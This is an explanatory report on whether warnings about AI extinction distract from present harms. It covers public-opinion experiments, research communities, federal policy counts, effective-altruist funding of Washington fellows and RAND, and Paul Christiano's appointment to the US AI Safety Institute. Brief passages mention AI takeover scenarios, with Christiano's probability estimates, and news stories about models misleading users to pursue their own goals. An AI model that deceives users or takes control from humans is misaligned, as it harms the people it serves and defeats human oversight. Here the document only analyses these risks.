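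Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In the third study, people in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, when they should have fallen if the distraction claim were true of public concern. In the third study they rose by 0.12 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were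 testing.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Estimated from the reported P value, the true effect in the third study probably lies between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That range is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the second study's, but it includes a small one.

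The experiments are good evidence that a handful of alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage. The ratings also do not force people to choose between risks, as they must when deciding how to spend limited time campaigning. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, is less careful and cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", without distinguishing the public from funders or governments.

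Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction does not hold the public's attention, it is also unlikely to draw attention away from other worries.

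There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction reduces media coverage of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist reporting on AI often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show what newspapers left out. A story about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software or one about a new phone. Finding out would require counting articles on present harms before and after the spring of 2023 and comparing them with coverage of a similar subject. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown by 2023, but searches measure readers' interest rather than coverage, and that interest might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

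### Why an agency is different

An agency with a fixed staff cannot spend more time on every risk, even if people become more worried about all of them. Suppose an agency employs 100 people, with 10 working on catastrophic risk and 90 on present harms. Its minister, alarmed by talk of extinction, raises the share working on catastrophic risk to 40 percent. If the agency stays the same size, 30 people stop working on present harms. If the minister also doubles the staff to 200, 120 people work on present harms, 30 more than before.

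In general, if N is the number of staff and s is the share working on catastrophic risk, the number left for present harms is

(1 − s) × N

When the share of an agency's staff working on extinction risk rises from 10 to 40 percent, the number working on present harms falls unless the total staff grows by a factor of at least 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). The distraction claim could therefore be true of one agency and false of another that heard the same warnings. Judging it requires knowing how the agency divided its staff, how its budget changed, and whether any extra money would have come without the warnings.

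Staff are not interchangeable, either. A specialist in dangerous pathogens can't take over the inspection of hiring software, so a change in an agency's priorities may show first in whom it recruits. The scarcest resource may be the time of the few senior people who decide what everyone else does. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, though it also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The committee, which presumably had such limits on staff time in mind, warned of distraction but did not measure it. No government appears to publish how its AI officials divide their time between types of risk, so any diversion of staff time can be examined only case by case, through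 budgets, job descriptions and the work an agency stops doing.

### Two research communities

Research is easier to measure, because papers have named authors and dates. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. By their classification, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

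Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same camp. The camps were also further apart than they would be by chance. Only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected within five co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

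Other findings are less dramatic than the paper's word "schism" suggests. About half of the authors in the network, 2,328 people, mixed the two vocabularies in their work. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a tiny elite. But the figure was still 52.9 percent when the labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the ordinary structure of the network, where a few people have many co-authors.

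None of this shows that the two camps compete. Researchers who train in different departments, publish at different conferences and apply to different funders will seldom collaborate, even if they are not competing. Separate funding should make it harder for one group to take the other's money. The groups would compete only if both wanted something they could not both have, such as the same university post, doctoral student or public grant. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument as one of the tensions behind the split but decline to judge it, and co-authorship data could not settle it.

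The similar number of papers on each side is mild evidence that ethics research has not collapsed, but the numbers depend heavily on the choice of conferences. Two specialist conferences on ethics and fairness contributed 1,473 papers to the original pool, while the one on secure and trustworthy machine learning contributed 130. A better test would track ethics research as a share of all AI research each year, to see whether it fell as safety research grew.

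In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) challenge the idea that safety research is mainly about extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, found by searching two academic databases and following citations from 11 influential papers, and sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when their data contain errors. Other papers dealt with poor monitoring, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a system) or agents that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

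If this picture is right, much of what is called safety research is about systems that people already use, so funding for it is not spent on speculative scenarios. However, the study's method made this result more likely. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for any paper on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, left out most preprints, and did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. They acknowledge these limits. A present-day engineering problem is also not the same as a present harm in Bender's sense. For example, making a facial recognition system work in bad light makes it more robust, but also makes it easier for the police to use for surveillance.

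### AlgorithmWatch's position

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights, makes the distraction claim but also takes long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful systems. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out its position. The organisation rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy. It prefers to assess AI systems for their effects on fundamental rights, and to investigate things like data centres, the conditions of workers who train AI, and chatbots that spread false information about elections.

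Loi and colleagues think that work on present risks and work on future risks could in principle support each other. They object to the longtermist habit of multiplying small probabilities by vast future populations, because no present harm can match the result and so "one framework is designed to override the other". This method also does not allow for rights that nobody may violate, however large the benefit. They suspect, too, that it favours disasters with short, easily modelled chains of causes. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone, but longtermists give this path to catastrophe much less attention than they give misaligned AI.

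This argument is better than the usual complaint about headlines because it explains why a decision-maker might neglect present harms on principle. But it applies only to people who make decisions that way. The movement's largest donors do not seem to follow the arithmetic to its conclusion, since the biggest share of their money has gone to global health. A minister who worries about an AI-assisted attack in the next five years can weigh that risk against discrimination in the ordinary way.

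AlgorithmWatch's evidence about resources is weaker. Loi and colleagues say that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, a figure they take from a 2023 overview on LessWrong. They also found that in late August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were advertising fewer research jobs on the companies' effects on society than on speculative dangers. These facts may show an imbalance, but neither shows that resources for one kind of research were taken from the other. If Open Philanthropy had not been concerned about AI risk, it would more likely have spent the money on malaria nets or animal welfare than on a laboratory studying biased algorithms.

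Displacement is more plausible inside companies and public research councils, which pay for both kinds of work. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions that some people lost their jobs for raising concerns about algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Those companies may have replaced research on present harms with alignment research, or they may have wanted to get rid of employees who criticised their products. Separating these explanations would require budgets broken down by subject over several years, and no company or public funder appears to have released figures that allow the comparison.

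### What the laws cover

Legislation offers the best data on what governments have paid attention to. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers. They recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned and whether it set out detailed measures against them. One document can mention several risks. The ten risks below are the most relevant to the dispute.

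| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
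| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

The risk most closely associated with effective altruism, an AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, appears in 38 of the 684 documents, as many as environmental harm. A risk mentioned so rarely can hardly have displaced other subjects in federal policy. The figures for dangerous capabilities and mass harm support the critics more, since both appear more often than discrimination. The harms to workers and the environment that Bender emphasises get almost no detailed treatment. But privacy and fraud are also present harms, and they appear more often than either catastrophic category.

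Hung and colleagues suggest another reason why jobs, inequality and the environment get so little space. These issues involve disputes over who should benefit and who should bear the burden, so agreement is hard to reach, and this would be true even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Their collection also leaves out most general laws, such as those against discrimination at work, which can apply to an employer's software without mentioning AI.

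The counts are approximate. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to classify the documents. They chose it after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, published by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that helped build the collection. MIT, whose researchers ran the project, warns that the models tended to find coverage where there was none. The counts also give a two-line amendment the same weight as a major executive order.

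More importantly, the published totals combine six years, so they can't show whether anything changed when extinction became a political subject in 2023. The documents are dated, so someone could check whether the share dealing with discrimination or working conditions fell after spring 2023, and whether it fell further than in a country where warnings of extinction received less attention. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

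## Effective altruist funding and staff in Washington in 2023

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about people whose salaries were funded by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. In December he reported that RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US government, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. He described a network pushing Washington to concentrate on long-term risks, and reported critics' fears that this would divert Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. His evidence that the network had placed staff in Washington was much stronger than his evidence that it had influenced policy or distracted Congress.

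### Who paid for the Horizon fellows and who chose them

The advisers in government came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with expertise in AI or biotechnology and places them in public offices and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Bordelon's findings for *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Senator Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, relied mainly on three colleagues, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for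 the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained how its fellowship works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training in how Washington works. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides want it. Horizon funds the fellow for one or two years, and the fellow and host agree on the work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted salaries high enough that people could afford to come, but low enough to deter anyone who would not later work for government pay.

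According to Lazzaro, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies, so the arrangement was legal. Lazzaro also called it covert, which is too strong because Horizon names its fellows on its website.

It is less clear how much control Open Philanthropy had over the fellowship. It incubated the program and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently from the beginning. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that the foundation had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. In a reply that The New American, a right-wing magazine, took from Politico, he said Horizon's founders had "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" until they had their own legal entity. The people choosing the first class were therefore working for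 the funder, whether or not it interfered.

Horizon's policy is to refuse money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. This stops donors from giving instructions, but they don't need to if applicants already share their concerns. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's November 2025 report *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. However, effective altruism's opportunities board listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy", and the board's readers are more likely than most engineers to worry about catastrophe.

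### What difference the fellows made

The critics Bordelon cited suspected that the fellows were steering legislation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Open Philanthropy was pushing for licensing because only a few rich companies, some of them in its own network, could comply. But Blumenthal's licensing plan had another obvious source in Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had recommended licences in public testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023. Blumenthal did not need a fellow to suggest the idea, although a fellow who had just left OpenAI might have helped work out the details. Congress never enacted the plan.

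The other three senators' offices are a better test of the fellows' influence. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a plan for AI legislation. It most prominently recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, and critics complained that it proposed little regulation of any kind. The fellows therefore had limited success if they were there to put catastrophic risk at the centre of the Senate's agenda.

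Some fellows worked on subjects that had little to do with extinction. Zwetsloot's examples included auditing AI tools for equity, studying technology infrastructure in Africa, and helping to run the health department's free Covid test programme. He chose the examples, so they may not be typical, but the equity audits address a present harm, and Open Philanthropy's money helped to support that work.

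### RAND and the executive order

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, connects most parts of the network. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Zwetsloot had worked. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Matheny held senior posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022 before moving to RAND. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board and was one of five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic.

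Much of the public information about RAND's role appears in a 2024 letter to Matheny from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. The Daily Beast opinion piece *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* puts the foundation's support at $25 million, perhaps because it counts other grants.

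Cruz also recounted Politico's finding that a senior information scientist at RAND and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4 of the order, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Another reply, in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), was that RAND exists to research important topics and share its work. Matheny had told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week.

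Some of those staff shared the worries of outsiders and political opponents. According to Politico, an employee at the meeting asked whether RAND's links to effective altruism were compatible with its reputation for objectivity. The question is not evidence that RAND's research was biased.

The drafts are better evidence for the influence claim than anything Bordelon found about Horizon, because they concern the wording of one document. Cruz also compared the order with six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed a technology centre at RAND, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it. Cruz found all six in the order. But the overlap does not establish who had the ideas first. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or Alstott may have recommended measures that he knew officials already favoured. An early White House draft without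 the reporting rules would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one.

Cruz's broader accusations are weaker. He argued that RAND had helped the administration censor social media and that the order would protect established AI companies. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of those companies, but most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny, who had stepped down as an Anthropic trustee in December 2023, as a current one. But Matheny was a trustee while RAND was advising the White House, so Cruz had good reason to ask about a conflict of interest.

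### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, just before the RAND story appeared, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST. NIST was setting up the US institute and planned to fund outside research through it. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) identifies the six as the leaders of the committee and of two subcommittees.

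Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that House members feared NIST would pay for research that companies kept secret, that used invalid evaluation methods, or that did little to reduce risk. The members wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from revision after expert criticism, and that researchers did not even agree on the field's scope or definitions. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award grants.

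The signatories were complaining about scientific standards, so the letter is closer to the claim that AI risks are fantasy than to the claim that effective altruists influence policy, although it did not call the risks imaginary. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about RAND, but the passages Nextgov quotes criticise the whole field and mention neither RAND nor effective altruism.

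The committee had its own Horizon fellow that autumn, but its leaders still criticised AI safety research in public. This is some evidence against the idea that an office adopts the network's views after hosting a fellow, although a single fellow on a committee's staff is a small test.

A NIST spokesperson said the agency would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to a *Wired* report that AIPressRoom reposted. Five days after the letter, NIST asked outside experts and companies for their views on testing AI models, but the timing may have been a coincidence.

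NIST had little money to give away. Locascio told a congressional hearing in 2024 that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than twice that in a single year. An agency with so little money is likely to depend on outside experts, including those whose salaries come from donors with strong views.

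### What selection does to advice

An adviser can be sincere and independent in office and still be there because a donor liked his views. The Examiner's report on CSET raises this difficulty, which applies to the whole network. While in the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 law, and Buchanan helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so no donor was paying for his government work. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

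This matters to anyone who relies on such advice. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and three advisers each tell her that it does. Assume that an adviser would say so 60 percent of the time if the risk were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not. Each warning is then twice as likely if the risk is real, so it doubles her odds. After *k* independent warnings,

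new odds = old odds × 2^*k*

Her odds start at 1 to 9. Three warnings raise them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent. This assumes the advisers formed their opinions separately, so they don't all make the same mistake for the same reason.

If all three advisers took their opinion from the same mentor, they count as one source, so the legislator's odds double only once, to 2 to 9, or 18 percent. If a funder chose them only because they believed in the risk, their agreement is no evidence, and she should stay at 10 percent. This assumes that the funder could easily have found three believers whether or not the risk was real, and that the legislator hears only their conclusions.

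Most real selection is less extreme. Suppose each adviser independently has a 50 percent chance of having been chosen by the funder for the belief alone. Each adviser would then warn her 80 percent of the time if the risk were real and 65 percent of the time if it were not. Three warnings would raise her estimate of the chance that the risk is real to about 17 percent.

A legislator who doesn't know how the funder chose her advisers might raise her estimate of the risk to 47 percent when she should have stayed near 10 percent. She would make the opposite mistake if three company lobbyists persuaded her that the risk was negligible.

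Horizon's fellows were probably between the extremes. Their hosts helped choose them, and the Examiner reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a congressional office that wanted a second opinion in 2023 could easily have gone to another group with the same funder. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) found that most of the city's new AI think tanks had links to effective altruism. One, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, got its funding from Rethink Priorities, which had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. The institute was coordinating with the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee, according to a person familiar with the matter.

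Shared funding does not explain every similarity between advocacy groups' views. Eric Gastfriend, who had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, said he was paying all the costs of his new organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, himself. Daniel Colson had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at every college, but had begun to distance himself from the movement. His AI Policy Institute, which met two dozen lawmakers within months of its launch, had anonymous donors from technology and finance. The two men had separate funding, but because both had been involved in effective altruism, a legislator who heard from both may not have been getting independent opinions.

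### Comparison with industry lobbying and other fellowships

The critics Bordelon cited saw a wealthy interest group buying access to government. Technology companies spent far more than Horizon, though the gap is smaller if the think tanks are included.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Horizon's first year as an independent non-profit | $2.66 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, 2023 | $16 million |
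| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, 2019–2021 | $97 million, or about $32 million a year |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2022 | nearly $69 million |

The five companies spent about 26 times as much on lobbying as Horizon spent on everything. Horizon, RAND and an average year of CSET's grants together come to about $51 million, which is not far short of the companies' total. But a fair comparison with that sum would also include what the companies give to think tanks and trade associations, which their lobbying figures leave out. The companies also lobby on tax, competition and other issues, and Lazzaro gives no separate figure for AI.

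Companies have since also begun to spend heavily on elections. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes multi-million-dollar advertising in 2025 and $100 million super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The backers of one super PAC network, Leading the Future, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

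Horizon was also much smaller than the best-known science fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The AAAS has placed scientists in Congress since 1973 and supports well over 200 fellows a year across the government. In December 2023 Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the AAAS. It was therefore neither new nor unique to effective altruism for an interested party to pay for congressional staff. The programmes also have financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $150,000 to the AAAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices.

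The number of fellows may understate their influence in offices that have no other expert. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to persuade donors to fund Horizon, says that fewer than 1 percent of people who earn AI doctorates go into government. It also quotes Cruz, later one of the network's fiercest critics, saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Several of the fellows worked for the senators who were leading on AI, whereas a dozen fellows spread evenly across Washington would have had little effect.

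### The network by 2026

The Examiner reported in November 2025 that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others had gone to the White House, the Departments of Defense and Commerce, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Many stayed in government afterwards, which is one of the programme's aims.

The Examiner concentrated on export controls, which many effective altruists support. One fellow had worked on them for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many Republicans favour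 such controls because they worry about China, so Banks might have introduced it anyway. Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. His description fits the AAAS fellows better than Horizon's, because AI companies were helping to pay for the AAAS fellows, while Horizon's main known donor was a foundation. However, the couple behind that foundation held a stake in Anthropic at the time. Horizon replied that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum and that the host organisation determines each fellow's work.

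The claim about donors is hard to check. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. About 40 percent came from two grants: $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $100,000 in 2022 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Nearly all the rest came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people give without being named in the recipient's filings. The largest of these grants was $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024. Many different donors may have given through these accounts, or some of the money may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

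Horizon has grown. Granted AI, a database of funders, gives Horizon's annual income as $13.3 million, five times what it spent in its first independent year. The fellowship has more than 85 fellows and alumni, according to the announcement for its 2026 round, and Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists salaries of $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows. In its 2025 review, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon says its programmes helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. That figure includes programmes other than the fellowship and depends on Horizon's own judgement of whom it helped.

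Donors have used the same model in journalism. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contribute. The number of fellows rose from 7 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors have any control over what the fellows write.

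The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that they often dealt with AI safety and regulation, with many angles that effective altruists like. Its examples include a few stories about models that mislead users to pursue the models' own goals. But it also lists articles on bigotry in AI models, deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy that data centres use. Funding these articles would not have helped the donors if they hoped to draw attention away from present harms.

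## Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024

In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, as head of AI safety at the US institute. Bender said that NIST, the agency that housed the institute, had been "directed to worry about these fantasy scenarios". She was blaming President Biden's executive order on AI, which NIST had to carry out regardless of whom it hired, while other critics complained about Christiano's links to effective altruism.

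### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, before the appointment was official, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source alleged that he had been rushed through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The decision supposedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

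The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not say where they worked, so they could have been NIST scientists or officials elsewhere who had heard about the dispute. It also did not say how many people were threatening to leave. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to VentureBeat when the story appeared. Nobody seems to have published a protest letter since, or named a scientist who resigned over the appointment.

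Other outlets soon repeated the story with more confidence. The Daily Beast wrote of a "mutiny brewing" at NIST. By the time of the official announcement, Fudzilla's *US AI Safety Institute hires a doomer to run things* (2024) was stating as fact that the agency's staff were unhappy with the choice.

Even if the sources were right, only one of their two complaints concerned effective altruism. One was that a cabinet secretary had pushed a candidate through without consultation, which a scientist might resent whatever the candidate believed. The other was about Christiano's associations, and it was a fear about what he might do in a job he hadn't started. Such fears still matter to NIST, because companies and foreign governments use its measurements only if they trust the people who make them.

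Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was the only named person VentureBeat quoted on the appointment. He argued on social media that a quick hire should be celebrated, since the executive order set NIST tight deadlines. But he told VentureBeat that he understood why NIST scientists would be apprehensive about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He said Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it made some of the agency's best scientists quit.

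### Christiano's job and qualifications

Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment on 16 April. Kelly had been the institute's director since February. She came from the White House, where she had worked on the executive order's provisions on competition, privacy, workers and consumers. Several reports, including Fudzilla's and TFTC's *‘AI Doomer’ Paul Christiano Appointed to Lead US AI Safety Efforts* (2024), nevertheless made it sound as if Christiano would run the institute.

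Christiano's job was to design and run tests of the most advanced AI models, focusing on capabilities that might threaten national security, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He would also advise on how others should run such tests and reduce the risks they found. Four other people joined the leadership that day, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who would consult civil society organisations, and Mark Latonero, who had advised the United Nations on human rights. Neither man's official biography mentions work on keeping advanced AI under human control, Christiano's speciality.

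Few people had better technical credentials for the job than Christiano. He has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and led OpenAI's work on aligning language models with human intentions, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. The technique helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Christiano then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend. He also started the project that later became METR, which was among the first to have outsiders test leading models for dangerous abilities.

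Kaushik called him "extremely qualified" for the tasks the order gave NIST, including those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That is true of the machine learning involved, but Christiano is not a biologist or a chemist. Someone who can get a model to produce all the information it has about a virus may not be able to tell whether that information would help a terrorist. The institute also needed weapons specialists, which is a reason to judge it by its whole team.

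Christiano had professional ties to the movement. The EA Forum's 2022 entry *Paul Christiano* lists him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and a board member of Ought, a non-profit that worked on using AI to help people reason. These ties do not establish that he called himself an effective altruist, but advising the movement's main funder is a closer connection than receiving a grant from it. Neither the Commerce Department's announcement nor his official NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), mentions Open Philanthropy or the Future of Humanity Institute.

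Both pages also omit that Christiano, like Jason Matheny, had been one of the trustees who oversee Anthropic. He stepped down in April 2024 to take the government job, and within months he was at an institute that tested models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, his former employer. These connections gave critics more reason to question the tests' independence than his philosophy did.

### What he meant by "doom"

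Most coverage attributed to Christiano an estimate of the chance of doom, usually 50 percent. He had set out his views in detail in an online post in April 2023, in which he distinguished several outcomes and defined powerful AI as AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Estimate | How the estimate is made up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control from humans | 22% | 15% for a takeover by systems that people build, and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds |
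| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% for deaths caused by an AI takeover, and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | The 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

Christiano estimated that in about half of AI takeovers, most people would still be alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. Most people could also die without a takeover, since they could use new technology to destroy each other. And humanity might ruin its future without a takeover or mass death, for example by making commitments it could never undo. Futures in which most people survive the first decade account for 26 of the 46 percentage points in the bottom row.

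The 50 percent figure came from Christiano, who had given roughly even odds of doom in a podcast interview the same month and put the chance of a ruined future at 46 percent in the post. In the same interview, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans died. TFTC kept the vague word "doom", but Fudzilla and The Daily Beast reported that he saw a 50 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The nearest figure in his post is 11 percent, for an AI takeover that kills most people. That is still too high for extinction, because he was counting any outcome in which more than half of humanity died.

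Christiano warned readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. He wrote that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 percent on another, and that the figures had "0.5 significant figures", meaning that even the first digit was unreliable. He added that only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his work, and that he didn't recommend deferring to that one either. Such rough estimates were an unusual thing to be known for at an agency that specialises in precise measurement, but a tester's estimate of the chance of catastrophe doesn't change the result of a test of whether a model can find flaws in software.

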